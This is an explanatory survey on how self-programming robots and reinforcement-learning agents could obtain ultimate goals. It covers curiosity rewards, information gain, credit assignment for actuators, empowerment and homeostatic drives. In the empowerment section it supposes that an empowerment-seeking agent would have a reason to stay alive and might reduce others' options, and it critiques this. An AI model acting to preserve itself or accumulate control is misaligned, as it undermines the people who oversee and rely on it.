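Burda and colleagues had not seen this happen in their games, so they built a test for it. An agent had to cross a maze of nine rooms and received a reward only at the end. Agents with only this reward never found the goal, while agents that also received a curiosity reward usually learned to reach it every time. The researchers then added a television and an action that switched it to a random channel. This drastically slowed learning, although some agents learned to reach the goal consistently after long training.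 The reward at the end of the maze gave these agents a reason to leave the television, which an agent with prediction error as its ultimate goal would not have.

### Learning progress and compression progress

Schmidhuber had identified the problem long before this experiment. *Driven by Compression Progress* (2008) recounts how his first curious systems, in 1990, received rewards for prediction error, on the optimistic assumption that a predictor improves wherever its error is high. By 1991 he was rewarding the predictor's improvement instead. An agent that watches noise then soon stops receiving rewards, because its errors are large but do not shrink.

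Later, Schmidhuber expressed improvement in terms of data compression. The agent stores everything it has observed and done, and a compressor looks for regularities that allow it to store this history in fewer bits. If $C(p, h)$ is the number of bits that compressor $p$ needs for history $h$, the reward for replacing an old compressor with a new one is

$$r = C(p_{\text{old}}, h) - C(p_{\text{new}}, h)$$

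Both compressors must work on the same history. Otherwise the agent could appear to make progress only because its latest observations were easy to compress. Suppose the agent has looked 100 times at a screen that always shows heads. A plain record of heads and tails takes 100 bits. If the compressor learns to write "heads, 100 times" in 10 bits, the agent's reward is 90 bits. If the screen had shown random coin tosses, no compressor could be expected to save any bits. Schmidhuber's agent therefore gets bored both in a dark room, where it has nothing left to learn, and in front of white noise, where it cannot learn anything.

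What counts as noise also depends on the compressor. The digits of pi look random to a program that only counts how often each digit follows another, but a short program can generate all of them. An agent with a weak compressor would stop studying pi and miss the regularity.

Measuring progress is hard in practice because an agent has to estimate how much it has learned while it is still learning. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (Hou, An and Du, 2025) uses two neural networks. One predicts the next observation, and the other estimates how large the first network's error would have been before its latest update. The reward is the estimated old error minus the actual new error, both on a logarithmic scale. The paper proves, under simplifying assumptions, that this reward is zero exactly when the agent has gained no information about its model.

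They tested the method on a simulated car in a valley, and measured the share of the car's possible combinations of position and speed that each agent visited. In the noisy version, an extra action froze the car and showed the agent random readings. The learning-progress agent covered 76.5% of the combinations without noise and 67.0% with it. Coverage by one of the prediction-error methods that Burda and colleagues used fell from 90.9% to 12.8%. Four of the six rival methods explored more than the learning-progress agent without noise, so its advantage was its resistance to distraction. Hou and colleagues still describe robust exploration under noise as an open problem.

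### Knowledge-seeking agents

Other researchers have studied what an ideal agent would do if knowledge were its only goal. They start from AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every computable environment, gives more weight to simpler ones, and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. Laurent Orseau's *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* argues that AIXI is not fully autonomous because a teacher has to supply its rewards, and proposes an agent that seeks knowledge instead and so needs no teacher.

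Aslanides, Leike and Hutter (2017), in *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, set out three versions. In each, the agent gives every possible environment $\nu$ a weight $w_\nu$, which is its degree of belief that $\nu$ is the real one. Its overall probability for an observation $e$ is

$$\xi(e) = \sum_\nu w_\nu\,\nu(e)$$

The Shannon agent's utility is $-\log \xi$ of its history, and the Square agent's is $-\xi$. Both are highest when the agent observes things it considered unlikely. The Kullback–Leibler agent's utility is its information gain, the drop in the entropy of the weights $w_\nu$ after an observation. Its utility is positive only if it becomes more certain about which environment it is in.

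The difference appears when an agent can look at either of two screens. One displays heads or tails at random, and the agent knows this. The other always displays the same symbol, but the agent does not yet know whether it is heads or tails. Before the first look, $\xi(\text{heads})$ is 1/2 for both screens, so the Shannon and Square agents value them equally. The Kullback–Leibler agent gains nothing from the random screen and 1 bit from the other. The table compares all the rewards described so far.

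| Reward | Random screen | Screen with one unknown symbol |
|---|---|---|
| AGINAO codelet that detects heads | 0.5 bits per run, for ever | Zero |
| Prediction error, or Shannon utility per look | 1 bit per look, for ever | 1 bit at the first look, then zero |
| Learning progress | Zero on average | Positive at first, then zero |
| Compression progress | Zero on average | Positive when the compressor finds the repetition, then close to zero |
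| Information gain | Zero | 1 bit at the first look, then zero |

*AIXIjs* (2017), a thesis by Aslanides, explains that the Shannon and Square agents explore well in deterministic environments, but a sufficiently rich source of noise can trap them. *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments* (Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter, 2013) shows that the Kullback–Leibler agent does not treat noise as information. This agent learns to predict even the consequences of actions it does not take, and it avoids traps it could not escape.

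These results concern ideal agents with unlimited computing power. Practical systems can only approximate information gain, and noise can still mislead them. In the simulations in *From Curiosity to Competence* (2025), an agent that sought information gain explored well in predictable worlds but had trouble in unpredictable ones. An agent that sought empowerment, meaning influence over its own future observations, did better in the unpredictable worlds. Combining the two rewards generally worked at least as well as either alone.

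Even exact calculation does not remove every problem. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) describes a hypothetical machine with an alarm that will either ring once after an unknown delay or never ring. At the start, the agent permanently chooses one of two modes. Inspection tells it whether the alarm will ever ring, then turns off the machine's display. Play leaves the display on, and the display responds to button presses with partly random digits and colours that follow a rule the agent already knows. The agent can hear the alarm in both modes, so inspection teaches it everything play could, and also whether the alarm will ever ring.

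The Shannon and Square agents always choose play. An agent that seeks information gain chooses inspection if it values early information more than late information or has a fixed deadline. Otherwise it is indifferent, because it expects to resolve its initial 2 bits of uncertainty about the alarm eventually in either mode. In play mode, a long enough silence makes the agent almost certain that the alarm will never ring, although no finite wait can rule out a later alarm.

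Viteri and colleagues also compare ways of measuring how much an agent's beliefs change. Suppose an agent can learn four unknown bits all at once, or learn three of them one at a time and never learn the fourth. Information gain is 4 bits for the first option and 3 for the second. If the reward is instead the sum of absolute changes in the agent's probabilities, the first option scores 1.875 and the second 3. The agent then chooses to learn less because learning in more steps scores higher, much as AGINAO can earn more by splitting one codelet into two.

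Information gain avoids these errors, but a knowledge-seeking robot in a simple world would eventually run out of things to learn. In the alarm example, the agent can expect to gain no more than 2 bits, however long it lives. Once it has learned all it can, every action is equally good by its own standard, so it has no reason to do anything.

### Is curiosity the deepest drive?

Skaba uses human behaviour to argue for making information the ultimate goal. Hunger seems to be one of our most basic drives, yet people have starved themselves to death for ideas. Skaba concludes that people must have a stronger motive than hunger, one that comes from their internal model of the world and seems to be a search for information. If this motive can overpower virtually any other drive, a robot's designers could treat external rewards as secondary.

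The example shows that another motive can override hunger, but not that this motive is curiosity. A prisoner on hunger strike usually wants an outcome, such as a release or a change in the law, and may not expect to learn anything from the strike. Death also ends further learning, so a person who cared most about gaining information would normally eat.

A drive also does not underlie another just because it sometimes overrides it. A hungry student may put down a fascinating book and go to lunch, but this does not show that curiosity is a form of hunger. The example better supports the more modest conclusion that people can value things they represent in thought more than relief from bodily discomfort. That leaves open what those things are, and a robot would still need a source for them.

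### Which knowledge matters

Even a robot that measured information gain perfectly and ignored all noise would have no way to tell important knowledge from trivia. If every seven-digit telephone number is equally likely, learning a stranger's number provides about 23 bits, while learning whether a mushroom is poisonous provides at most 1 bit. The numbers in a telephone directory are not noise, because each stays the same and the robot can learn it, so a robot that seeks information gain would read the directory before finding out whether the mushroom is poisonous.

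Compression progress handles this case better, since a list of random numbers contains no regularity to discover. But its reward for learning a regularity depends on how much of the robot's history that regularity helps to compress. A robot in a room with striped wallpaper sees the stripes all day and may hear a smoke alarm once. It would save far more bits by learning the pattern of the stripes than by learning what the alarm means.

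Information measures also don't distinguish good outcomes from bad ones. Orseau and colleagues' agent has a reason to avoid traps, because a trap would stop it from learning. It has no similar reason to protect other people's property, and it might learn a lot by dropping a vase. Schmidhuber explicitly sets aside the possibility that curiosity is harmful and may "kill the cat".

In Schmidhuber's framework, the agent's total reward combines a curiosity reward with an external one, so curiosity is not meant to be the only goal. Schmidhuber writes that the real goal of many such systems is to solve problems that someone else has set. Curiosity is useful because external rewards are often rare, and a better understanding of the world helps an agent find them. Burda and colleagues likewise hope to use curiosity to improve performance on tasks that people care about. In both cases, information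 is something like a derived goal that the designers build in from the start.

This usefulness is the best reason to reward information when nobody knows what a robot will need to do. Viteri and colleagues use a mathematical result that supports this reasoning. If an agent can reproduce all the evidence that another way of acting would have provided, it can make any later decision at least as well as if it had acted that way. An agent that explored completely would be ready for any goal it later received.

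Complete exploration is often impossible, though. In another of their examples, an agent faces two unknown bits, and its first action reveals one and permanently hides the other. If each bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, the agent gains 1 bit of information whichever it chooses. One bit might be whether a mushroom is poisonous and the other whether a coin in a locked box lies heads up, and an agent that only maximizes information gain would have no reason to prefer learning about the mushroom. Viteri and colleagues propose a score that can rank such choices, but somebody has to choose the weights it uses to set priorities among the things an agent could find out.

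## How a system learns what its actuators are worth

A robot must move to learn most things, but AGINAO starts without knowing what any of its motors do. It knows only how many inputs each actuator takes and the minimum number of values each input needs. It does not know that a certain actuator moves the left arm, or whether a larger number moves the arm farther. Its sensors are just as unfamiliar, and Skaba notes that such a system may not even know at first which parts are sensors and which are actuators.

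Suppose the robot raises its arm and its reward rises a moment later. The arm may have come into the camera's view and given some codelets a pattern to match. But the reward may instead have risen because the head turned at the same time or someone switched on a lamp. The delay between an action and its effect is also unknown, because the motor takes time to move, the surroundings take time to respond, and the codelets take time to process new readings. Researchers call the problem of working out which earlier action caused a later gain or loss "credit assignment".

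AGINAO computes a codelet's reward from the share of inputs that the codelet sorts as matches. It cannot value an actuator this way, because an actuator takes a command and moves something, without sorting any inputs. An actuator cannot gain value from later codelets either, because nothing comes after it in the hierarchy.

Skaba therefore judges an actuator by what happens to the global reward $R$, the fading total that all the codelets share, after the actuator moves. The resulting value $A$ then feeds back into the link that leads to the actuator:

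$$Q \leftarrow Q + \alpha\,[\,\gamma A - Q\,]$$

In this way, codelets that lead to a useful movement also gain value. The system makes a separate copy of an actuator for each place in the hierarchy where it connects that actuator. It values each copy independently, because raising an arm may be useful in one situation but not in another.

### Firing an actuator and updating its value

Moving a motor takes far more energy than running a few hundred instructions. Skaba gives each movement a cost $C$, in the same units as the processing budget, and a single run of a codelet can rarely pay it. The system could save up contributions until they covered the cost, but one codelet might send a command to move the arm left and another a command to move it right, and adding their contributions would make no sense. Each request instead fires the actuator with a probability equal to the resources it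 brings, $s$, divided by the cost:

$$p = \frac{s}{C}$$

If a movement requires 200 units and each request supplies 10, each request has a 0.05 probability of producing the movement. Twenty such requests produce one movement on average, the same number as saving up the units would.

When the actuator fires, the system records the current global reward $R_{t_0}$ and suspends the run. After a delay it looks at the global reward again and updates the actuator's value:

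$$A \leftarrow A + \alpha\,[\,\delta\,(R_t - R_{t_0}) - X\,]$$

Here $\alpha$ is the learning rate and $X$ is the cost converted into bits. Other actuators may have fired during the delay, so each receives only a share $\delta$ of the change. Skaba sets this share to $1/N$, where $N$ is the number of actuators that have fired but not yet been updated. The system deletes any copy whose value falls below a threshold.

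Suppose the learning rate is 0.1, the global reward rises by 2.0, and the deduction for an actuator's movement is 0.3. If four actuators are waiting, each gets a share of 0.5, and this actuator's value rises by 0.1 × (0.5 − 0.3) = 0.02. If eight are waiting, each share is 0.25, and its value falls by 0.005 for the same movement.

The equal split also rewards actuators that did nothing useful. Suppose the arm caused the whole rise in the second case, and one of the other seven actuators was a finger motor with a cost of 0.05. The finger's value rises by 0.1 × (0.25 − 0.05) = 0.02 while the arm's falls. Repetition would correct some of these errors. If the finger moved at random moments, it would coincide with falls in reward about as often as with rises, and its cost would gradually lower its value. But if a loud noise triggered both the arm and the finger every time, the finger would keep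 sharing the credit however long the robot practised.

Another problem is that the printed rule for actuators accumulates results instead of averaging them. The rule for codelets subtracts the old value $Q$ at each update, so $Q$ settles near the average result, but the rule for actuators has no such term. With four actuators waiting, the net gain in the example is 0.2 per movement. An averaging rule would settle at 0.2, while the printed rule raises the value by 2 after 100 movements and by 20 after 1,000. An actuator with ten times the net gain would need ten movements to gain 2, so the value depends on both how useful a movement is and how often the robot has made it. Skaba intends the evaluation to fade out once the system has established what an actuator does, and makes new copies less likely as the total value of the existing ones grows. This does not by itself stop the existing values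 from growing.

Skaba acknowledges that the global reward fluctuates even when no motor moves, and restricts the method to simple reflexes that take a couple of seconds at most. A better version would work out which codelets each actuator affects and after what delay, then credit the actuator only with the changes in those codelets' rewards. Skaba had not built this version because testing every combination of actuator, codelet and delay would take too much computation for a robot that learns in real time.

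### What the experiment measured

The first account of the rule left the length of the delay open, and Skaba later ran an experiment to estimate it. The robot learned undisturbed for 50 seconds. Software then added a strong signal to the camera's view for 100 milliseconds, followed by a 2-second break, and repeated this 30 times while learning continued. Skaba recorded the global reward every 10 milliseconds and summed the recordings over the 30 repetitions, which makes a regular response stand out from random fluctuations. The response peaked about 300 milliseconds after the signal began.

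This was the delay between a change in the image and a change in reward. No motor caused the image to change, so the delay does not include the time an arm needs to move or the surroundings need to respond. It is a reasonable first guess at how long the system should wait, but the experiment did not test whether AGINAO could learn the value of an actuator.

### Learning what the motors do

Pierce and Kuipers (1997), in *Map Learning with Uninterpreted Sensors and Effectors*, treated what a motor does and what it is worth as separate questions. Their simulated robot moved around a six-by-four-metre room. It had 29 sensors: 24 distance sensors, one of them defective, a battery gauge and a four-part compass. Two motor signals drove its left and right treads. The learning agent received 29 unlabelled numbers and could send two. The only other information it had was that nothing changed when both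 signals were zero.

The agent first sent random commands for five minutes, holding each for one second. It treated two sensors as similar if they tended to have similar readings at the same moment and a similar spread of readings over time. Neighbouring distance sensors met both criteria, so by linking each sensor to its neighbours in a chain, the agent collected all 23 working distance sensors into one group. It then looked for positions that put similar sensors close together, and found a ring with a gap at the defective sensor.

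Once the agent had learned how its sensors were arranged, it could detect motion across them. It tried each of 32 combinations of the two motor signals many times in different places and averaged the motion that followed each one. Principal component analysis, a statistical method, reduced these averages to a few basic patterns, and the agent looked for commands that produced each pattern. It ended up with one control for turning and one for advancing, although neither tread does either alone.

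Averaging over many places removed the effects of particular walls and obstacles. But Pierce and Kuipers also assumed a static world, in which nothing changes unless the robot moves, the robot stops the instant its motors do, and no one else is present. These assumptions remove most of what makes credit assignment hard for AGINAO. *Learning from Uninterpreted Experience in the SSH*, a later paper by Kuipers, Beeson and colleagues, describes the work as having solved "a very restricted version" of the problem and reports efforts to extend it to physical robots. Even with a complete solution, a robot would learn only that a command turns it left, and it would still need a reason to turn left.

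### What would have happened otherwise

AGINAO would not need to split credit equally if it could compare what happened with what would have happened without the movement. Suppose the reward rises by 2.0 when the robot raises its arm just as someone switches on a lamp. If the lamp alone would have raised the reward by 1.9, the arm deserves credit for 0.1, no matter how many other motors were running. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) describes this counterfactual reasoning as three steps. The system infers the hidden circumstances of the episode, changes the action while holding those circumstances fixed, and predicts the result. If it infers the circumstances badly, the prediction may be plausible but have little to do with the episode that took place.

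*Hindsight Credit Assignment* (2019) estimated how relevant an action was to the outcome that followed it. *Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2020) illustrates the next step with a football match. Alice plays rather badly, but her team wins because Megan, a teammate she has never met, is very good. If Alice had expected a 50% chance of winning, the victory would seem to show that she played well. Once she accounts for Megan's skill, the expected chance rises to nearly 100%, and her credit falls to nearly zero. This correction is valid only because Megan's skill did not depend on Alice's play. If a robot corrected for the new position of its arm, which its own action had caused, it would subtract the effect it was trying to measure.

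Comparing one action at a time can also assign too much credit. Suppose a robot needs both hands to lift a box, and lifting it raises the reward by 2.0. Without either hand the gain would have been zero, so each hand is credited with 2.0, for a total of 4.0. *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (Li, Lee and Bareinboim, 2026) avoids this with the Shapley value, a rule from game theory that averages an action's contribution over different combinations of the other actions. The left hand adds nothing when the right is idle and 2.0 when the right is lifting, so it receives 1.0, as does the right. A head motor that made no difference receives nothing, whereas an equal split among the three would give it 0.67. The paper applies the rule to one agent's successive actions, but the arithmetic is the same for motors that run at the same time.

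They tested whether their method could distinguish skill from luck. In a task of 100 steps, the first action leads to one of two branches. The last action determines the reward on one branch, and a coin toss determines it on the other. The last action should receive credit only on the branch where it matters, and the first action should receive more credit when it leads to that branch. None of the prominent earlier methods they examined assigned both credits correctly. Their method outperformed all the others when they added random noise to the rewards, but several older methods did as well or better without noise.

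The tasks were small, and the method needs a simulator that can replay an episode with different actions. In another task, which used 16 replays per episode, it learned in fewer episodes than competing methods but used no less simulation in total. The credit also depends on what the agent would otherwise have done. In a small grid where an agent had to fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal, nearly every step earned similar credit when compared with random movement, but the steps after the door earned almost none when compared with an agent that already knew how to walk towards the goal. A robot that uses this method to value its motors therefore needs a standard of normal behaviour as well as a reward.

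A physical robot has no perfect simulator of its surroundings, but it may be able to learn a model that partly replaces one. In *Look Back*, Kim, Abbasov and colleagues (2026) train models to predict how a different action would have changed an episode that really happened. If someone switched on a lamp during the episode, such a model would not have to predict that, because the episode already includes the light.

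One of their experiments closely resembles Skaba's problem. Several agents are each shown a number and try to match it, and all receive the same reward, based on their combined errors. Ordinary learning methods got worse quickly as the number of agents grew, because each agent's reward depended mostly on what the others did. Agents with learned counterfactual models did much better with the same number of real trials. They needed one real trial per update, while replaying the alternatives for eight agents in the real task would have taken 25.

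Kim and colleagues also trained agents on the Chrome browser's dinosaur game, in which the player jumps over or ducks under obstacles. Over fifteen training runs, agents that used a counterfactual model hit 3.77% of obstacles on average, compared with 7.89% for agents whose model generated each alternative future from scratch. The second group's results varied so much that a few bad runs may account for most of the difference. The game also suits the method, because obstacles appear regardless of what the player does. A household robot's movements can change how people around it behave, so the circumstances are harder to hold fixed.

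Language-model agents face a version of this problem when they use several software tools and receive one score for a whole session. *TRACER* (2026) trains such an agent to decide how much of each tool's output to keep. It first divides the penalty for a failure equally among the active tools, much as Skaba divides a change in reward among actuators. It then adds a counterfactual correction based on a learned model's estimate of how much smaller the penalty would have been if the agent had kept a given tool's output in full.

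All these methods measure an action's effect on a reward that someone has already chosen. AGINAO's global reward can be high when the robot faces an untuned television, and perfect credit assignment would then correctly rank the motor that turns the robot's head towards the screen as its most valuable.

### Empowerment

Another approach gives control a value of its own. Empowerment, which Klyubin and colleagues introduced in 2005, measures how much an agent's actions can influence what it later senses. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, define it as

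$$\mathfrak{E} = \max_{p(a)} I(S_{t+1}; A_t)$$

Here $A_t$ is the action and $S_{t+1}$ is the sensor reading that follows. The mutual information $I$ is the number of bits the reading gives about the action, and the maximum is over all ways of choosing actions. Empowerment is the most information the agent could send to its own sensors through the world. If each action has only one possible result, empowerment equals the base-2 logarithm of the number of different readings the agent can produce.

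Suppose a robot on a grid senses its position and can move north, south, east or west, or stay where it is. In the open, these five actions lead to five different squares, so its empowerment is $\log_2 5$, or about 2.32 bits. In a corner, two of the moves run into walls and leave the robot where it is, just as staying put does. Only three outcomes remain, and empowerment falls to $\log_2 3$, or about 1.58 bits. In two steps, the robot can reach 13 squares from the open and 6 from the corner, so its two-step empowerment is about 3.70 bits in the open and 2.58 bits in the corner.

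The measure also gives each actuator a value. If the robot in the open lost the motor that moves it east and west, it could reach only three squares, so that motor is worth 2.32 − 1.58 = 0.74 bits there. A motor that has no effect the robot can sense is worth nothing. Random images on a television don't add to the measure either, because they don't depend on what the robot does.

An actuator's value under this measure depends on the agent's sensors. Salge and colleagues describe a grid with a box that the agent can push. If the agent can sense the box, its empowerment is higher near it, because different routes to the same square leave the box in different places. If the agent cannot sense the box, its empowerment is the same everywhere, even though its actions change the world just as much. Klyubin and colleagues used simulated evolution to find the sensors and actuators that maximised empowerment.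 The best sensor layouts were often quite specific, but many sets of actuators did equally well, so empowerment may give a designer little help in choosing between actuators.

Computing empowerment requires knowing what each action does, so the system still has to solve the credit assignment problem. A robot whose arm always moves when a lamp comes on could mistake the light for an effect of its arm. To check whether its arm causes the light, it has to vary its movements independently of the lamp. Evaluating long plans also takes a lot of computation, because five actions allow almost ten million ten-step sequences.

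Belikov (2026), in *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*, explains a cheaper estimate that works as a reward during learning. The system trains a model $q$ to guess which action led from state $s$ to the next state $s'$, and compares this guess with the probability $\pi$ that the agent would choose that action anyway:

$$r = \log q(a \mid s, s') - \log \pi(a \mid s)$$

In the open, a robot that chooses its five actions equally often receives an average reward of 2.32 bits per step, since its new position always reveals the action. In the corner it averages only 1.37 bits, because three of the five actions have the same result. It would reach its empowerment of 1.58 bits there if it produced the three possible outcomes equally often. The average reward can never exceed the true empowerment, so an agent whose reward rises has either found a place with more options or used its options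 in a way that makes their results easier to tell apart.

*Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (2025) uses empowerment to assess how capable such agents are, and defines it over states of the environment so that it measures real influence and not just control over observations. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) adapts it to several agents acting at once, because the single-agent definition does not carry over directly. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) compares empowerment with the energy it takes, an idea close to Skaba's charge for each movement.

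### Is control worth having?

Salge and colleagues argue for empowerment by pointing out that most people would rather own a corkscrew than not, without checking whether they have any wine to open. People also generally prefer to be healthy, rich and free, which keeps options open for goals they may have later. An agent with no empowerment cannot make any change that it could perceive. Salge and colleagues equate this with death, so an agent that seeks empowerment has a reason to stay alive. Empowerment may also help an agent learn. *Empowerment Gain and Causal Model Construction* (2025) argues that an agent necessarily gains empowerment when it learns an accurate causal model of the world, and that gaining empowerment improves the model.

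These are good reasons to value control as a means, but control has odd consequences as an ultimate goal. If the charging plate is in a corner, a wheeled robot that looks one step ahead will avoid it, because the robot has more options in the middle of the room. It would have a reason to charge only if it looked far enough ahead to foresee a flat battery. But looking further ahead can also remove the differences in empowerment between places. In a maze of 100 squares where the robot can reach every square within its planning horizon, its empowerment is $\log_2 100$ everywhere, so it has no reason to prefer any square. Salge and colleagues call this the "Tragedy of the Greek Gods" and conclude that empowerment is useful only for agents with limited power and perception.

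A robot can also gain a lot of control over something trivial. Belikov notes that an agent may stay in a small area if it can switch between many states there. A television remote with 100 channels would give a robot 6.64 bits of control over what its camera sees, nearly three times as much as open floor gives it over its position. The robot would no longer get stuck watching a random television, but it could get stuck changing channels. A robot that could write directly to its own sensor memory would have even more control over its readings. *Prediction and Empowerment* (2026) therefore has a separate count for control that works through a change in the environment.

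An agent that values only having options has no purpose to use them for. Opening the last bottle of wine leaves fewer things to do with it, so a robot that maximised empowerment would have a reason to keep the bottle unopened and hold on to the corkscrew. It might also take options away from others. Salge and colleagues report that in some shared environments, one agent can increase its empowerment only by reducing another's.

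*Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) compares two ways to measure a person's power, which a robot is trying to increase. One is the person's empowerment, and the other is how likely the person would be to attain each goal on a list. A robot that maximises empowerment may choose a panel with ten switches for decorative lights, which provides 10 bits of control, over a single button that opens a door the person needs to go through. In simulations of randomly generated environments, the two measures were correlated but agreed on the best state only about half the time. The paper also proves that a high enough chance of attaining the listed goals guarantees a minimum amount of empowerment, while no amount of empowerment guarantees that the person can attain any of them. But to measure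 attainment, someone has to draw up the list of goals, which empowerment was supposed to make unnecessary.

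## Bodily needs and survival as ultimate goals

An animal dies if it gets too hot, too cold or too hungry, so it must avoid all three whatever else it does, and nobody has to specify these goals for it. Some researchers think a machine could get its ultimate goals the same way, from the conditions it must maintain to keep existing. In *Narrow and general intelligence*, Markose, Prescott and colleagues (2026) report that many editors of a journal collection on the subject trace the general scope of human intelligence to the need to keep the body in balance.

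### Essential variables

The British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby, a pioneer of cybernetics (the study of control in animals and machines), worked out this idea in the 1950s. He used the term "essential variables" for quantities closely linked to survival, such as body temperature, blood sugar and oxygen intake. Di Paolo (2006) explains in a lecture that an organism risks disintegration if it fails to keep these variables within viable limits.

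Ashby (1956), in *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, describes the brain as a means to survival, like eyes and claws. He defines survival exactly, using the set of states in which a mouse's essential variables are within their limits. An event, such as meeting a cat, changes the mouse's state, and the mouse survives the event if the new state is always in this set. Ashby points out that this is the same as the mathematical stability of a set, so theorems about stability also apply to survival.

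Ashby's design for an adaptive system has two feedback loops. *Design for a Self-Regenerating Organization* illustrates one of them with a kitten that adjusts its distance from a fire to stay warm without getting burned. The other loop runs through the essential variables. When these leave their limits, the system keeps changing how it reacts until they stay within bounds.

A self-programming robot could use the same test, rewriting its programs when its battery voltage or motor temperature leaves the safe range and keeping them otherwise. It can run this test with a voltmeter and a thermometer, without a definition of intelligence. But like any state goal, the test can't rank two programs that both pass.

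### Homeostatic reinforcement learning

Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, turn bodily need into a graded reward. They describe the body by $N$ variables, $h_1$ to $h_N$, each with an ideal value or set point $h_i^*$. The drive is the distance of the body's state $H_t$ from the set point:

$$D(H_t) = \sqrt[m]{\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left|h_i^* - h_{i,t}\right|^{n}}$$

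The numbers $m$ and $n$ control how steeply the drive rises. If both are 2, it is the ordinary straight-line distance. The reward for any event is the amount by which it reduces the drive:

$$r_t = D(H_t) - D(H_{t+1})$$

With one variable and $n = 2m$, the drive is the squared deviation from the set point. If a robot's charge is 4 units below its set point, its drive is 16. Gaining 2 units reduces the drive to 4 and earns a reward of 12. The next 2 units reduce the drive to 0 and earn 4. Another 2 would overshoot the set point, raising the drive back to 4 and earning −4. The reward therefore falls as the need does, unlike AGINAO's reward for familiar patterns.

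Needs can also compete. If $n$ is 4 and $m$ is 2, an animal that reduces its hunger from 4 to 2 gets a reward of 12 when it is not thirsty, but only about 6.1 when its thirst is also at 4. Keramati and Gutkin connect this effect to experiments in which hunger suppressed sexual behaviour. A steep drive also discourages risk. With squared deviations, four steps at a distance of 1 give a total drive of 4, while a single step at a distance of 4 gives a drive of 16.

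Their main result is that maximising this reward amounts to keeping the body stable. Let $\gamma$ be the discount factor, set below 1. For a path of $w$ steps that ends at the set point, most of the terms in the sum of rewards combine, leaving

$$\sum_{t=0}^{w-1}\gamma^t r_t = D(H_0) - (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{w-1}\gamma^t D(H_{t+1})$$

The initial drive $D(H_0)$ is fixed and $1-\gamma$ is positive, so the path that maximizes discounted reward also minimizes discounted deviation. The table compares three ways for the robot to recover from a deficit of 4 in two steps, with $\gamma = 0.9$.

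| Deficit at each step | Reward without discounting | Discounted deviation | Discounted reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 2, 0 | 16 | 4 | 15.6 |
| 4, 4, 0 | 16 | 16 | 14.4 |
| 4, 6, 0 | 16 | 36 | 12.4 |

Without discounting, the three paths give the same total reward, because the robot regains on the way back whatever it loses on the way out. The robot would then have no reason to avoid a dangerous detour. Keramati and Gutkin suggest that this is why animals discount future rewards.

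An agent that looks ahead will sometimes move away from its set point on purpose. In one experiment, rats received a signal before daily injections of alcohol, which lowers body temperature. This drop in temperature gradually disappeared over eight days. On the ninth day the rats received the signal without the alcohol, and their temperature rose above normal. Keramati and Gutkin's simulated agent learned the same response, because warming up before the alcohol takes effect reduces its total deviation from the set point.

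A system with one life also can't learn that a state is fatal by trying it. In another simulation, an agent started 30 units from its set point, moved one unit at a time and never got more than 40 units away in a million trials. It learned from the small penalties along the way and turned back. This works when danger increases gradually, but a robot at the top of a staircase gets no small penalties before it falls.

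The reward also depends on the body's estimate of what it has consumed. Thirsty animals learned to work for water they drank, but not for the same amount delivered directly to the stomach. Keramati and Gutkin explain this by proposing that animals judge food and water by taste, before digestion has any effect. On this account, saccharin is rewarding because its taste makes the animal overestimate its value. The link between reward and stability holds only if these estimates are right on average.

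Keramati and Gutkin take the set points as given. They suggest that evolution determined them, and they accept that survival may be only a means to reproduction. They also leave open how to treat rewards that don't correspond to a regulated bodily variable, such as social contact or novelty.

### Active inference and the dark room

Active inference, a theory developed by the neuroscientist Karl Friston and others, uses no separate reward. An organism has a model that assigns probabilities to its possible states and sensations, and it acts to avoid improbable ones. The surprise of a state is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is its probability. Organisms usually cannot calculate surprise directly, so in the theory they minimise an upper limit on it, called free energy. Preferred sensations act as goals because the model assigns them high probability. If it assigns a high probability to a body temperature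 of 37°C, being cold is surprising, and the organism moves towards warmth.

Keramati and Gutkin propose that their drive is equivalent to this surprise if the probability of a bodily state is proportional to $e^{-D(H)}$. If the drive is the squared distance from the set point, a state 2 units away is about 55 times less probable than the set point, and a state 4 units away is about 9 million times less probable.

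Curious agents that seek prediction error maximise a quantity of the same form, $-\log p$. However, their $p$ is a forecast learned from experience, while in active inference $p$ also reflects what the organism needs. An animal may learn over a long winter to expect cold without coming to prefer it.

Critics ask why an organism that avoids surprise doesn't find a dark, silent room and stay there. Defenders of active inference reply that surprise depends on the organism's model. An animal whose model predicts a full stomach will find its growing hunger increasingly surprising, so it will leave to look for food. Later versions of the theory also favour actions that reduce uncertainty, such as turning on a light.

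This reply explains why animals leave dark rooms, but it relies on preferences already in the model. If designers gave a robot a model in which darkness and silence were the most probable sensations, it would have good reason to stay in the room. So would a robot that preferred only a full battery, if the room had a charging plate and there was nothing useful to learn outside. Active inference explains how preferences can guide action, but someone still has to give a robot its preferences.

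### What would make a need the system's own?

Ezequiel Di Paolo objected in 2003 that labelling a robot's battery level "essential" does not make it the robot's own concern. The designer could have attached the same label to the number of times the left wheel had turned, and the robot would have regulated that number in the same way. An organism's essential variables are different because they belong to the processes that build and repair the organism, which ceases to exist if those processes fail.

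Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio proposed in 2019 that engineers build robots from soft, vulnerable materials, so that a robot's actions could have real consequences for its body. *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality* (Yoshida and Man, 2024) defines vulnerability as a circular relation in which a body's condition affects its ability to look after that condition. *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (2025) uses the same definition for its simulated agents. For example, an overheated motor may lose power, so the robot takes longer to reach the shade and gets even hotter, whereas a number in memory that affects nothing else has no such consequences.

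One way to test whether a robot's need is real is to imagine the programmers deleting every mention of it from the code. If they deleted every mention of the battery, it would still run down and the robot would still stop, so the robot does depend on charge. Deleting the wheel count would have no effect.

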